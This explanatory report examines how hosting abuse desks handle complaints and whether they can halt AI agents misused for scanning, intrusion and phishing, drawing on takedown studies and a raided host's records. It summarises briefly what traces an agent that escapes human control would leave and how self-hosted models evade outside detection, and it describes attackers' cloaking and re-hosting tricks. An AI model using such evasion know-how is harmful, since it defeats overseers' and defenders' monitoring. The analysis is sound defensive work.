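# Hosting Provider Abuse Desks as an Enforcement Point Against Misused AI Agents

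## How an abuse report works, and what an AI agent's attack shows a host

A hosting provider, or host, is a company that rents out servers, virtual servers or web space. Some hosts are one-person businesses and some are large clouds, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Online crime usually needs one of their machines, for example to serve a phishing page or to run a program that guesses passwords around the clock. Hosts therefore keep an abuse desk, the staff and systems that receive complaints about customers and decide what to do. The desk's authority comes from a contract, because every customer agrees to an acceptable-use policy that sets out what they may not do with the service. AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs* defines abuse as any use that breaks the company's acceptable-use policy or service terms.

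An AI agent is a model connected to tools and software that let it carry out many steps towards a goal. Attackers now use agents to scan networks, break into them, steal data and run phishing campaigns. Much of this traffic passes through servers the attackers have rented or hijacked, where the hosting provider can cut it off. How often providers can do so depends on how complaints reach them and how much of an agent's attack a complaint can describe.

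### The route of a complaint

Suppose a company's logs show thousands of failed logins from a single IP address. The address has no name attached, but it belongs to a block that one of five regional registries has allocated to a network operator. In Europe that registry is the RIPE NCC, which runs a public tool where the victim can enter the address and get a mailbox for complaints. RIPE NCC's *How to Find Abuse Contact Information* warns that the mailbox belongs to an internet provider or other network operator, "not the abuser".

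RIPE NCC's *Abuse Contact Management in the RIPE Database* requires network operators to publish an abuse mailbox and the registry to validate it at least once a year. Angela Dall'Ara, writing on the registry's RIPE Labs site, explains that the check verifies that the mailbox can receive messages. It does not show that anybody reads them, and the RIPE NCC says it can do nothing if an operator chooses not to reply.

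The host uses the details in an abuse report to trace an address to a customer. AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs* lists what the company needs: the source address and port, the target, the date, time and time zone, and log extracts that show how intense the activity was and how long it lasted. The time is essential because a cloud provider can give the same address to several customers in one day. AWS looks for the customer who held the address when the activity took place and notifies them, but never tells the complainant who the customer is.

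According to *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026), the host can then ignore the report, notify the customer and wait, help to fix the problem, suspend the server, or terminate the customer. The Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), an industry body, advises hosts to confirm that the complaint is valid, notify the customer, point out which terms the customer may have broken, allow time for a repair and check that the repair worked (M3AAWG, 2015). If the customer does nothing, M3AAWG says the host should suspend them, then terminate them if the abuse continues. It also says hosts should consider the size of the account and how long the customer has been with them before terminating, so a large, long-standing customer can presumably expect more patience than a new one. The guidance is voluntary, though the law in some places requires a host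 at least to assess a report.

The large companies give customers a deadline to respond. AWS warns that it may block resources or suspend an account if the customer does not answer a notice within 24 hours. When it does suspend, AWS tries to disable only the resource causing the problem.

This process suits a customer who is also a victim, such as a shop whose outdated website software let a phisher in. That customer wants to know and will probably clean up. If the customer is the attacker, the notice gives them a warning to move. M3AAWG therefore exempts fraudulent accounts from many of the usual steps and tells hosts to avoid alerting them. But the host has to work out whether the customer is a victim or the attacker, and a log extract showing failed logins looks the same in both cases.

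In practice, abuse desks are less orderly than the guidance suggests. *Behind the Curtain* (Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with staff at 24 hosting firms and web agencies about how they handle reports from outsiders. Larger firms had a dedicated abuse department, while in smaller ones a single employee might do everything. Most firms had few or no written rules, so the decision usually fell to whoever opened the message. Nearly all said they would act on evidence of ongoing malicious activity such as phishing, spam or malware. These firms had agreed to be interviewed and were describing their own conduct, so their answers probably make the industry look better than it is. Bijmans and colleagues studied seized records from a host with a bad reputation and found that its abuse desk was much more selective.

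### Resellers and content delivery networks

An abuse report often has to pass through more parties than one host and one customer. A reseller rents servers from a host and rents them out to others, and the public records may name only the company that owns the block of addresses. That company gets the complaint and has to forward it. One virtual-server firm in the study by Stivala and colleagues rented all its equipment and owned no addresses, so it heard about abuse only through its own provider. Resellers can also sell to other resellers, and M3AAWG notes that each extra layer can add delay.

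A complaint about an AI agent may have to pass through a reseller. According to its *Terms of Service* (2026), OneClickClaw, a small Greek business, rents out servers with the open-source agent OpenClaw already installed, and these servers run on the infrastructure of Webdock in Denmark. OneClickClaw's *Infrastructure Terms* apply Webdock's rules to the end customer, including bans on port scanning and on brute-force attacks (guessing passwords by trying huge numbers of them). Nothing suggests that OneClickClaw shelters attackers. But if a customer's agent started scanning and the address led back to Webdock, the victim's complaint would have to go to Webdock, then to OneClickClaw, and then to the customer, who might not know what the agent had been doing.

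Contracts make each customer responsible for the customers below it. AWS, for instance, holds its customers responsible for what their own users do. A host therefore knows whom to blame, but a reseller can enforce the rule only if it reads its mail and knows its clients. One reseller had missed the recent reports and pleaded that "we can't control every client," in a message that Bijmans and colleagues found among the seized records.

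A content delivery network places its own machines between a website and its visitors to speed up delivery and absorb attacks, so anyone who looks up the site finds the network's address instead of the host's. Cloudflare, a large company of this type, describes two roles in *Our approach to abuse*. For most of the sites that people complain about, it only passes traffic through. It cannot delete a page on someone else's server, so it forwards the complaint to the website's operator and the host, and gives the host the site's real address, which the complainant could not see. For a small minority of complaints, Cloudflare itself hosts the content through products such as Cloudflare Pages and Workers. It can then remove the material or disable access to it.

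A pass-through company cannot erase a phishing page, but it can stop shielding it. Cloudflare's *Customer abuse report obligations* lists suspension or termination of service among the possible results when a customer fails to deal with a report. Forwarding a report can fail in two ways. The website's operator may be the phisher, which is presumably why Cloudflare lets people who file some kinds of complaint ask it not to forward the report to the operator. The host may also ignore the report. The mailboxes that Bijmans and colleagues examined contained folders named "Ignore - Cloudflare".

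A content delivery network is most useful for hiding the address of a server that victims visit, such as one hosting a phishing page. It does less to hide the source of a scan, because the scanner opens the connection itself and the victim logs the address it came from. To hide that address, an attacker has to send the traffic through another machine.

### Which complaints come first

*Abuse Desk Common Practices*, an older M3AAWG guide, says that desks rarely have enough staff for the thousands of complaints and escalations that arrive each day. Desks therefore have to rank them. The 2015 guidance suggests the following order, with a few minor entries omitted here.

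| Priority | Kinds of complaint |
|---|---|
| P0, critical | Child exploitation; offensive or harmful content; data theft from the corporation |
| P1, high | Command-and-control servers, from which attackers direct infected machines; distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic; data theft on or from the network |
| P2, medium | Malware; phishing sites; brute-force attacks |
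| P3, low | Spam; "hacking/cracking"; remote file injection |
| P4, very low | Defaced websites; exploitable services; port scanning; comment spam |

The priority of copyright complaints varies. In North America they tend to rank as P1 or P2, because hosts there need to answer them to keep their legal protection.

Port scanning means probing a machine's numbered entry points to see which services respond. It is a common first sign of an automated attack, but it has the lowest priority in the table (P4). An intruder usually scans first, then perhaps guesses passwords (P2), then steals data (P1), so the complaint that arrives early enough to prevent harm ranks last.

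This is fairly reasonable because scans are constant, most lead to nothing, and some come from legitimate research and security services. Firewalls and decoy systems report them automatically and in bulk, so a desk that investigated every report would have time for little else. The host that Bijmans and colleagues studied mostly left automated scanning reports unanswered. M3AAWG doesn't treat its own order as binding and asks for case-by-case assessment. It says, for example, that a massive spam campaign may deserve attention before the control server of a dormant botnet (a network of infected machines). It also suggests prioritising reports from senders who have proved reliable. A host could likewise prioritise reports of fast, agent-driven scans if it could recognise them.

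Acceptable-use policies are often stricter on paper than in practice. For example, the hosting company RAKsmart's *Abuse Policy updated* (2026) groups port scanning with phishing, DDoS attacks and spam, and sets a $30 penalty. That gives the abuse desk grounds to act on a scan, but how soon someone opens the complaint depends on staffing and how the desk ranks complaints.

### The three machines in an agent's attack

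An agent works in a loop. Software on the agent server tracks the goal and sends a description of the current situation to the model, which runs on a model server. The model server returns the next step, such as a command to test a list of addresses for open login pages. The agent server carries out the command, adds the result to the description, and sends the updated description back to the model. Traffic reaches the victim from the attack-facing server, the machine whose address appears in the victim's logs.

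In the simplest setup, the agent server and the attack-facing server are the same rented machine. A more careful attacker separates them and routes the scans through another rented server or one that belongs to somebody else. The model server usually has yet another owner. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that once a model is in use, the developer who trained it, the company that runs it for others and the user who sends it queries are generally different parties. A single intrusion can therefore involve four companies (the developer, the company running the model and the hosts of the other two servers), but only one of them gets the complaint.

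*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines what an outsider could observe about various kinds of agent. The paper is about AI systems that slip out of human control, but a criminal's agent would leave much the same traces. One example is Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. It can run on the user's own machine, with access to files and tools there, while all the reasoning happens on Anthropic's side. Each step of reasoning requires an encrypted request to a known address. A hosting provider could therefore see that the agent's server keeps contacting a model vendor, but could not read the requests.

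Traffic to model vendors is weak evidence of a crime. The experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed considered it the most reliable signal now available for detecting agents, but so many ordinary developers produce it that volume alone proves little. Only unusual scale or timing stands out. An agent that calls a vendor's model can also run on a consumer laptop, so an attacker doesn't need a host for it.

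The model server exposes even less to outsiders. It runs the trained model, a process called inference, and returns the results to the agent server without contacting the victim. If a vendor operates the machine, it normally logs each request and may be able to spot an attack in progress, although some vendors let business customers switch off the logging of what they send and receive. An attacker can also rent powerful hardware and install a self-hosted model, which no vendor monitors. The cloud provider that owns the hardware then sees only that the machine is busy. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether a cloud provider could detect misuse from its computing pattern, such as very heavy inference spent on finding vulnerabilities in code, but leaves open whether such use would look unusual enough to notice. If the model runs on the attacker's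 own hardware, no cloud provider is involved, and Bollinger and colleagues put the traces visible from outside at close to zero.

A victim sees the scans, the login attempts, the phishing page or the connection that carried off the data. All of these lead to the attack-facing server, so the complaint normally names only that machine. The server may not belong to the attacker. In an intrusion that Google described in September 2026, the agents' traffic came from the addresses of an organisation whose cloud the attacker had already broken into, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). A complaint about that traffic would have named a victim. Victims generally can't see an agent's requests to the model vendor. The one real exception is an agent that runs inside a victim's network, because its requests start there and the victim's own logs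 could record them.

Shutting down the server that carries out an attack interrupts it, but if the attacker has kept the agent on a separate server, the agent can continue from a new address. In Google's case, the agents changed addresses without an operator's help, and the attacker collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. AWS gives customers 24 hours to answer a notice. A host also can't suspend an attacker who isn't using its servers. Early in 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon's analysts documented the campaign, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026) reports that none of it ran on AWS, so Amazon's abuse desk had no customer to suspend. It is unclear whether a system that relies on complaints can act soon enough,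 on the right machine, and in enough countries.

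## Phishing sites: how quickly they come down and how much harm that prevents

The best evidence on the speed of takedowns comes from phishing. A takedown makes a harmful site, server or domain unreachable, for example when a host deletes a page or a registrar (a company that sells domain names) suspends a domain. A phishing page has to be public for victims to reach it, so researchers can visit it every half hour and record when it disappears. They can't do this with a port scan, which leaves nothing to revisit.

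### How long the sites stay online

In an early study, *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (2007), Moore and Clayton collected eight weeks of reports from PhishTank, where volunteers verify suspected phishing addresses, and tested each site twice an hour. Excluding those run by one large gang, 1,695 sites were still up at the first check. Their mean lifetime was 62 hours and the median was 20. Although 57% disappeared within a day of the report, the longest-lived stayed up for over seventeen weeks.

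The gap between mean and median lifetimes matters because a site can catch victims for as long as it is up. The lifetimes fit a lognormal curve, in which most values are small and a few are very large. On that curve, the longest-lived tenth of sites account for about 57% of all the hours online, and the shorter-lived half for only about 7%. A host that takes down the typical site an hour sooner therefore reduces total exposure very little, and would do more by looking for complaints it has overlooked.

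Moore and Clayton also made a rough estimate of the number of victims. They used daily visitor figures from twenty hijacked websites that published their statistics, and 414 responses that phishers had left exposed, about half of which were obvious fakes. They concluded that a site had about 18 victims if it came down within a day, and 8 more for each further day. The average site would have had about 30 victims, so removing it after one day would have spared about 12 of them. The samples are small, and one site drew over 500 responses in one day.

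Hosts removed phishing pages at very different speeds. The median phishing page on Yahoo's free web space lasted 7 hours after the report, compared with 38 hours at the free host by.ru. Phishers began using the Italian host alice.it in April 2007, and it removed nothing until early May, then became much faster. On average, phishing pages on each of the five free hosts compared came down sooner than ordinary phishing sites. Moore and Clayton's explanation is that a free host can delete a page at the first sign of trouble, while a commercial host worries about disrupting a paying customer.

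Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, ran a similar but much larger study, checking 286,237 phishing addresses every 30 minutes. The addresses came from a feed run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body. The mean lifetime was 54 hours and the median was 5.5 hours. The typical site now seems to come down three or four times as fast as in 2007, but the mean has hardly changed because some sites still stay up far longer. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different feeds and counted sites differently.

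It is harder to tell who took the sites down. Lee and colleagues sorted 90,356 phishing domains by the last error their crawler recorded. In 67% of cases the domain name no longer led to any address, in 27% the server answered but the page was gone, and in 5% the connection timed out. About 44% of the names that no longer led to an address were at web-hosting services such as Wix, where the host controls the customer's subdomain and can delete it along with the account. Registrars may have disabled other names, and phishers may have abandoned some themselves, so we can't tell from these figures what share of the removals hosts made.

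Fifty-four percent of the addresses were on Cloudflare's network, but this doesn't show whether Cloudflare hosted the pages or only passed traffic to them.

Neither team measured handling time, the time from a report's arrival to the host's action. Both measured from when an address entered a public feed, and the host may learn of it much later or never. Measuring handling time requires a host's own records, such as the seized archive that Bijmans and colleagues studied. Both teams' measurements also leave out whatever happened before anyone reported the site, which is a serious omission.

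### How one gang outlasted the removals

In early 2007 about half of all PhishTank reports concerned a single group, the rock-phish gang. The gang hijacked computers and made them relay traffic to hidden servers elsewhere that held up to 20 fake bank sites at a time and collected victims' passwords. It then bought short, meaningless domain names and pointed them at whichever relays were working. When a relay disappeared, the names switched to another.

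During the study the gang also introduced a system called fast-flux, in which a domain name pointed to five machines for a short time and then to another five. Moore and Clayton tracked the names and the machines separately.

| What they tracked | Number | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing sites | 1,695 | 62 hours | 20 hours |
| Rock-phish domains | 421 | 95 hours | 55 hours |
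| Rock-phish machines | 125 | 172 hours | 26 hours |
| Fast-flux domains | 57 | 196 hours | 111 hours |
| Fast-flux machines | 4,287 | 139 hours | 18 hours |

Half of the rock-phish machines were gone in about 26 hours, not much longer than an ordinary phishing site. The domains lasted twice as long because they didn't depend on any one machine. With fast-flux the difference was sixfold. (Defenders mostly ignored individual fast-flux machines, so abuse desks probably deserve little credit for their short lives.)

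The gang replaced machines almost as soon as it lost them. The correlation between machines removed and machines added on a given day was 0.74, which made Moore and Clayton suspect automation. For domains it was only 0.34, and they think the gang was still choosing those by hand. They found almost no link between the days hosts removed machines and the days registrars removed domains, so hosts and registrars were apparently not coordinating. All the gang's sites relied on the same set of machines to translate their domain names into addresses, and the sites failed completely only once in the eight weeks, when all of those machines stopped working.

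### Who asks for the removal

Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, found that child sexual abuse images were the slowest content to come down, even though they are illegal almost everywhere and M3AAWG puts them at the top of its priority list. The study used records from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, covering 2,585 website domains reported in 2007. The mean lifetime was 719 hours, or 30 days, and the median was 12 days. Images later reappeared on 41% of the sites.

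In January 2008, phishing sites impersonating one e-commerce company lasted about four hours on average if the company knew about them, and over 100 hours if it had missed them. Some of the missed sites may have been harder to find or on slower hosts, so the lack of a complaint may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is very large for sites that impersonated the same company in the same month.

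Moore and Clayton conclude that the incentives of whoever requests a takedown matter more than any other factor, including legal penalties and the attackers' technical tricks. A company losing money to a phishing page keeps pressing the host until the page is removed. The British hotline passed reports about foreign sites to the authorities or a partner hotline in the country concerned, which had less reason to hurry.

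How quickly content comes down also depends on the incentives of whoever receives the report. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images to X, formerly Twitter, and reported half as copyright infringements and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed every image in the first group within 25 hours and none in the second group in over three weeks. The reporters' motivation can't explain the difference, because the same people made both sets of complaints. X probably acted on the copyright complaints because ignoring them could put its legal protection under US law at risk. X is a social network, not a hosting provider, but a host's abuse desk must also decide which complaints are dangerous to ignore.

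Practice also helps. For *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime* (2016), Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson interviewed 24 people who between them had taken part in roughly 1.3 million takedowns. The police officers had managed about 119 takedowns per year of experience, and the staff of specialist takedown companies about 21,600. The paper warns against comparing these figures closely, since organisations count takedowns differently and have different jobs, but it still judges the police far less effective than the companies. Specialist companies know how different hosts want to be contacted, whether by ticket, an encrypted list of addresses or a phone call in Mandarin. Netcraft's *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* gives the company's median takedown time as 33 minutes. Netcraft sells takedowns, so this figure is advertising, but direct connections to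 hosts could plausibly allow such speeds.

Fast phishing takedowns show what a motivated complainant can achieve, but complaints about an AI agent's scans often come from an automated firewall or from a company that has lost nothing yet, and nobody is going to phone the host's call centre about them. Hosts are unlikely to act as quickly on these early signs of an intrusion unless someone takes on the job of pressing them to.

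### When the victims arrive

Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, found a way to count victims directly. Many phishing pages load images from the company they impersonate or send victims to its real website afterwards, and both leave traces in the company's logs. The team worked with a large financial company, which Lee and colleagues identify as PayPal, and matched a year of its logs to 404,628 phishing addresses. Cookies (small files that websites store in a visitor's browser) often identified which customer had visited a phishing page, and the company could see whether that customer's account later suffered fraud.

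The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last. Anti-phishing organisations detected it almost nine hours in, by which time 63% of the victims had already visited. The rest arrived at a slower rate over the next twelve hours or so. Complaints from the public were no quicker, as the first report from a recipient came an average of 9.6 hours after a campaign's first email.

The lifetime studies miss this period, which lasts nine hours and includes most of the victims. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people may visit a site before it enters their feed, but they wrongly call this window minimal, citing Oest and colleagues as support. A site that disappears 5.5 hours after its listing may look like a quick success, although most of the damage happened before it was listed.

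When Oest and colleagues grouped the attacks by domain, the largest tenth accounted for 89% of the victims. Eleven of the twenty largest campaigns lasted ten days or more, and the biggest ran from January to September 2019. Others were over quickly, including one that drew almost 50,000 recorded visits in a single day.

The big campaigns used tricks that also work against an abuse desk. Every campaign the team inspected showed a harmless page or an error to visitors who looked like security staff or automated checkers. Several showed a fake notice that the domain had been suspended. A host's employee who opened the link in an abuse report might see that notice and close the ticket.

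These results cover one company's customers, and the method detected only about 39% of the known phishing hostnames aimed at that company. It misses phishing sites that copy every image and never link back to the real site. The results are still better evidence of harm than site lifetimes are, because they record people as well as how long sites stayed online.

### How much harm a removal averts

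A simple formula helps to show what speed is worth. Suppose an attack would harm people at an even rate for L hours, and the site goes down T hours after the first victim arrives. Then

share of harm averted = max(0, 1 − T/L).

With L = 21, removing a site after 10 hours prevents about 52% of the harm, removing it after 20 hours prevents about 5%, and removing it after 21 hours or more prevents none.

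T includes the time it takes somebody to notice the attack and complain, and the host controls only the time after the complaint. If detection takes 8 hours and 44 minutes, as in the data from Oest and colleagues, then by the formula a host that acted immediately on detection would prevent 58% of the harm. If the site stays up for another 5.5 hours, the median that Lee and colleagues found, the share falls to about 32%.

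Because 63% of victims arrive before a phishing site is detected, even removing it immediately on detection could spare only the other 37%. The formula, which assumes victims arrive evenly, therefore overstates the benefit of a faster abuse desk and understates the benefit of earlier detection.

In another way, the formula understates the harm that removals avert. L should be how long the attack would have lasted without interference, but the 21 hours that Oest and colleagues measured already include the effects of spam filters, browser warnings and takedowns. Without these, many attacks would have lasted longer and a removal would have averted more harm. Moore and Clayton saw that people often kept entering their details until the site went down. A fake PayPal page on the Niger Water Basin Authority's website collected responses for a month and a half. For the campaign that ran from January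 to September 2019, removal at hour 20 would have averted over 99% of the harm by this formula, provided that the attacker didn't put the pages up somewhere else.

### What happens when the attacker moves

Re-hosting means moving an attack to a new server, address or domain after a takedown. If each server lasts T hours and the attacker then needs g hours to bring up the next one, the attack is offline for g/(T + g) of the time. The table gives examples, with the number of moves the attacker has to make in a week.

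| Time to removal (T) | Offline if the gap (g) is 1 hour | Offline if the gap is 5 minutes | Moves per week with a 5-minute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 4.8% | 0.4% | 8 |
| 5.5 hours | 15% | 1.5% | 30 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 7.7% | 155 |

To keep an attack offline even half the time, hosts have to remove each server as quickly as the attacker can replace it.

The formula assumes that the attacker uses one server at a time, never runs out of new ones, and loses no victims when switching servers. But attackers can easily run more than one at once. With two servers that fail independently, T = 20 hours and g = 1 hour, both are down only about 0.2% of the time. Apart from its single outage, the rock-phish gang always had at least two machines working.

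The assumption about victims is more doubtful. Taking down a site makes the emails that link directly to it harmless, so the phisher has to send new ones. The formula leaves out this benefit. Attackers reduce it by sending victims through a redirect, an intermediate link that they can point at a new page. Only 4% of the phishing emails that Oest and colleagues matched to a site contained the address of the final page. In one Instagram campaign that Lee and colleagues describe, the attackers changed the redirected addresses nine times within 24 hours.

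Oest and colleagues encountered re-hosting when they manually reported the sophisticated campaigns to hosts and anti-phishing organisations. By the time many of the original addresses had reached the browsers' warning systems, the attackers had moved to other subdomains or paths, and the researchers had to start reporting again.

An AI agent that scans for weak servers opens the connections itself, so it doesn't need its victims to follow it to a new address. It can continue from there at once, as the agents in Google's case did without an operator's help. The re-hosting formula therefore fits scanning better than phishing, which is bad for defenders.

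### The supply of new sites

The gap g depends on how easily attackers can get replacements, and phishers seem to have plenty. *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025), an annual survey by the consulting firm Interisle, counted 1.96 million distinct phishing sites from May 2024 to April 2025. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*, which carries Interisle's later figures, gives 4.25 million for the following year, or about 11,600 a day. Fuller reporting may account for part of the increase. Interisle classified 77% of the phishing domains in its 2025 survey as registered for a malicious purpose. It also found that 37% were registered in bulk, and a phisher with hundreds of spare names can replace a lost one in minutes.

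Around 2016, however, one takedown company told Hutchings and colleagues that about 80% of phishing attacks were hosted on hijacked sites. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because this one counts attacks and the previous figure counts domain names. If phishers have moved from hijacking sites to setting up their own, fewer of the customers that abuse desks contact are victims who would welcome a notice.

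Website builders and developer platforms give each user a subdomain, usually within minutes and often for free. These services accounted for 13% of phishing attacks in Interisle's 2025 survey and about 10% of a much larger total a year later. The share was 7% from May to July 2026, according to the Cybercrime Information Center, but that was still over 100,000 attacks.

*Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) explains why these providers attract phishers. Companies tend to trust the provider's main domain and every address under it. Each address comes with a valid security certificate, and some providers now offer AI tools that can produce a near copy of a brand's page with a working login form. In principle, such a provider can remove the account, the page and the name in one step, because it controls all three. But the phisher can open another account just as easily, so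 g is close to zero unless the provider makes signing up harder.

That suggests hosts should try to lengthen g as well as shorten T. With a removal time of 20 hours, raising the gap from five minutes to five hours would keep an attack offline 20% of the time. Cutting the removal time to one hour but leaving the gap at five minutes would keep it offline only 7.7% of the time. Interisle recommends measures that would lengthen the gap, such as verifying customers, vetting those who want many accounts or domains at once, and suspending all of a phisher's related accounts together. Such checks would cause some delay for legitimate customers, which is presumably why many providers avoid them.

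### Costs to the attacker and warnings in the browser

Besides keeping phishing sites offline for longer, faster removal raises attackers' expenses by forcing them to move more often. With each removal, the attacker loses a server and perhaps a domain name, and has to do some work to set up again. If a move costs $10 and takes five minutes, the attacker pays about $80 a week when hosts take 20 hours to remove a site and about $1,550 when they take one hour. Some attackers who barely make a profit would give up.

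For phishing, though, $10 is a small sum. Moore and Clayton used the research firm Gartner's estimate that each victim of identity theft loses $572. With 18 victims on the first day, a single site would cause losses of about $10,000. The phisher's share would be smaller but would still pay for many new servers. The cost argument is stronger when removal takes away something the attacker can't replace cheaply. The rock-phish gang's hand-picked domains fit that description better than its hijacked machines did. An agent that sets up phishing servers by itself would lower labour costs, though it would still need accounts, names and a way to pay for them.

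Browser warnings can also supplement takedown. Browsers check addresses against blocklists, which are published lists of addresses to refuse, and show a warning before opening a listed page. Oest and colleagues estimated the effect from the share of successful thefts that occurred in browsers with built-in warnings. Two hours after detection, phishing was less than half as effective as before, and from the seventh hour its effectiveness was at 10% or less. Many hosts would still not have dealt with the complaint by then.

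Lee and colleagues' results are much less encouraging. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist behind Chrome, Safari and Firefox, listed only 18% of their phishing addresses. Of the sites it listed, 84% were already down by the time they were listed, and the other 16% stayed up for another 7.2 days on average. (The paper's summary presents the 16% as a share of all phishing sites, but its results describe a share of Google's detections, which would make it about 3% of the sample.) The two studies can both be right because Oest and colleagues counted victims, while Lee and colleagues counted addresses. A blocklist that catches the big campaigns can protect most people while missing most sites. Browsers can also detect phishing from a page's features, which a comparison of lists wouldn't pick up.

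A takedown protects people who don't get phishing warnings. About 8% of the victim traffic that Oest and colleagues recorded came from Samsung's browser, which as far as they knew had no such warnings at the time. The impersonated company can still help people who have already typed in a password. Fraudulent transactions came 5.2 days after the visit on average, which often leaves time to secure the account. Some companies told Hutchings and colleagues that they ignore minor phishing sites and focus on catching stolen passwords when someone tries to use them.

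Browser warnings can protect people from phishing sites, but they don't protect a company that an agent is scanning. The company's firewall can use a blocklist to block known scanners, but an entry stops helping as soon as the agent changes its IP address.

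## Inside one provider's abuse desk: 1.3 million reports over nine years

Bijmans and colleagues studied nine years of tickets and abuse mail seized from a hosting company with a long-standing reputation for abuse. Dutch financial investigators raided the company in September 2020. The records show what it did with the complaints it received.

The researchers don't name the company. It has its own data centre in the Netherlands. It has served thousands of customers since the early 2000s, but fewer than five people wrote to them. It has ranked among the worst hosts on industry lists since the early 2010s. It used three brand names during the nine years, moved its registration to the Seychelles, and was still in business in 2025.

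### Matching reports to customers and notifications

The researchers collected messages from outside the provider that went to an abuse address or had "abuse" in the subject line, then removed spam, newsletters and bounced mail. That left 1,309,540 abuse reports from 9,594 senders. They sorted the reports by keywords such as "phish" and "portscan", and when they checked 100 by hand, 95% were in the right category.

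For each report, they then identified the customer who held the address when the report arrived. They looked first in the host's list of current assignments, then in its log of changes to each machine, and finally in its contracts for shared servers. This worked for 86% of the reports, which concerned 3,114 customers.

Finally, the researchers checked whether the host had told the customer. A client notification passes a complaint to the host's customer but doesn't remove anything. The host's staff had posted 1,891 notifications inside the complaint's own ticket. Another 7,336 were separate messages, which the researchers matched to reports from the previous two weeks that mentioned the same address. One notification could therefore cover many reports, and one covered 1,575 automated spam complaints from a single day.

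The researchers found no report for 3,120 notifications, perhaps because the complainant had phoned or staff had deleted the email. They counted each of these notifications as a response to one missing report. When in doubt, they assumed that the host had acted, so the results probably favor the host.

Even so, the researchers could link only 2.6% of the reports to a notification. About three-quarters of them concerned copyright or trademarks, and the host almost always ignored those. Among the rest, the researchers could link 9.7% to a notification. The table leaves out about 48,000 reports that they couldn't classify.

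| Kind of complaint | Reports | Share linked to a notification | Median time to notify | Customers reported | Notifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse and other harmful content | 9,247 | 45.6% | 0 hours | 334 | 3,125 |
| Spam | 40,118 | 19.0% | 34.0 hours | 907 | 1,436 |
| Command-and-control servers and DDoS attacks | 9,480 | 11.1% | 27.5 hours | 1,221 | 757 |
| Malware, phishing and brute-force attacks | 146,572 | 8.6% | 67.7 hours | 1,980 | 2,862 |
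| Port scanning and comment spam | 68,546 | 3.9% | 46.6 hours | 1,575 | 1,046 |
| Copyright and trademarks | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 123.7 hours | 832 | 867 |

The median times cover only the complaints that led to a notification. For scanning and comment spam, only about one report in fifty produced a notification within two days. The order also differs from M3AAWG's recommended order, which puts spam below phishing and malware.

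The share of reports passed on is a harsh measure, because a single notification can deal with a customer who drew hundreds of complaints. The host's record looks better when customers are counted instead, but still not good. There were 1,575 customers reported for scanning or comment spam and the host sent only 1,046 notifications about them, so it never notified at least a third of those customers. One customer drew 29,623 such reports in two years, with no apparent effect on how often the host passed them on.

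### Why some senders got a response

The host's response depended heavily on who complained. Spamhaus publishes blocklists that mail providers use. The host notified its customers about 60% of Spamhaus's spam reports, 83% of its listings of scanners and comment spammers, and 84% of its reports of botnet control servers.

If the spam continues, Spamhaus can extend a listing from one address to the block around it and eventually to the host's whole network, so that innocent customers can't send email either. In December 2011 the host told a customer that it had ignored the first listings ("we didn't care") and objected only after Spamhaus had listed all of the host's addresses. The evidence against that customer was presumably just as good when the first listings appeared.

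The threat of a Spamhaus listing didn't always make the host clean up. Sometimes the host offered a workaround, such as relaying mail through unlisted addresses. It was stricter about botnet control servers, giving customers six hours to fix the problem and automatically suspending those who didn't react.

Level 3 was a large upstream network that connected hosts to the rest of the internet. It forwarded complaints about violations of its own acceptable-use policy, and the host sent 93 notifications in response. Bijmans and colleagues suggest that the host feared losing its connection.

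In copyright cases, the host responded to people who might take it to court. It gave customers 12 to 24 hours to deal with complaints from BREIN, a private Dutch copyright watchdog, because "we cannot afford problems with these people". NetResult, which sent takedown requests under US law, filed 126,085 reports, but the researchers could link these to only four notifications. When a customer asked about that law, the host replied that it wasn't in the USA.

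Cloudflare forwarded more than 30,000 copyright complaints, of which 1,247 led to a notification. The outcome depended on who had complained to Cloudflare. BREIN's complaints still led to notifications when they arrived through Cloudflare, but most others still did not.

The host passed on many phishing reports from the takedown companies Netcraft (72%) and PhishLabs (54%), even without an obvious threat from either. Both companies check each case before reporting it and supply details that save the abuse desk work, and Netcraft keeps watching the page until it is gone. But Netcraft's reputation didn't help with every kind of complaint, as the host also kept a folder called "Ignore - Netcraft fakeshop" containing 2,653 emails.

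Automated complaints were the least effective. Fail2Ban, a popular program that blocks an address after several failed logins, can also email a complaint to that address's network. It generated at least 57,562 reports, or 39% of the malware, phishing and brute-force category, and these rarely led to a notification. One operator of decoy systems sent 30,467 automatic reports of comment spam and never got a response. Another system sent the same DDoS complaint every 15 seconds. Such mail can bury reports a desk would otherwise act on.

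The pattern makes economic sense. Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues (2017), in *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime*, point out that abuse often does no direct harm to the company whose network it uses, while dealing with customers costs money. Internet providers put the cost of a support call at €8 to €16. Hosts lose money when customers pay with stolen cards, but ignoring a Fail2Ban email costs them nothing. On a RIPE mailing list, jordipalet (2026) quotes Suresh Ramasubramanian's remark that hosts lax about abuse reports still act quite fast against criminals who pay with stolen cards.

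### The complaint portal and the four terminated customers

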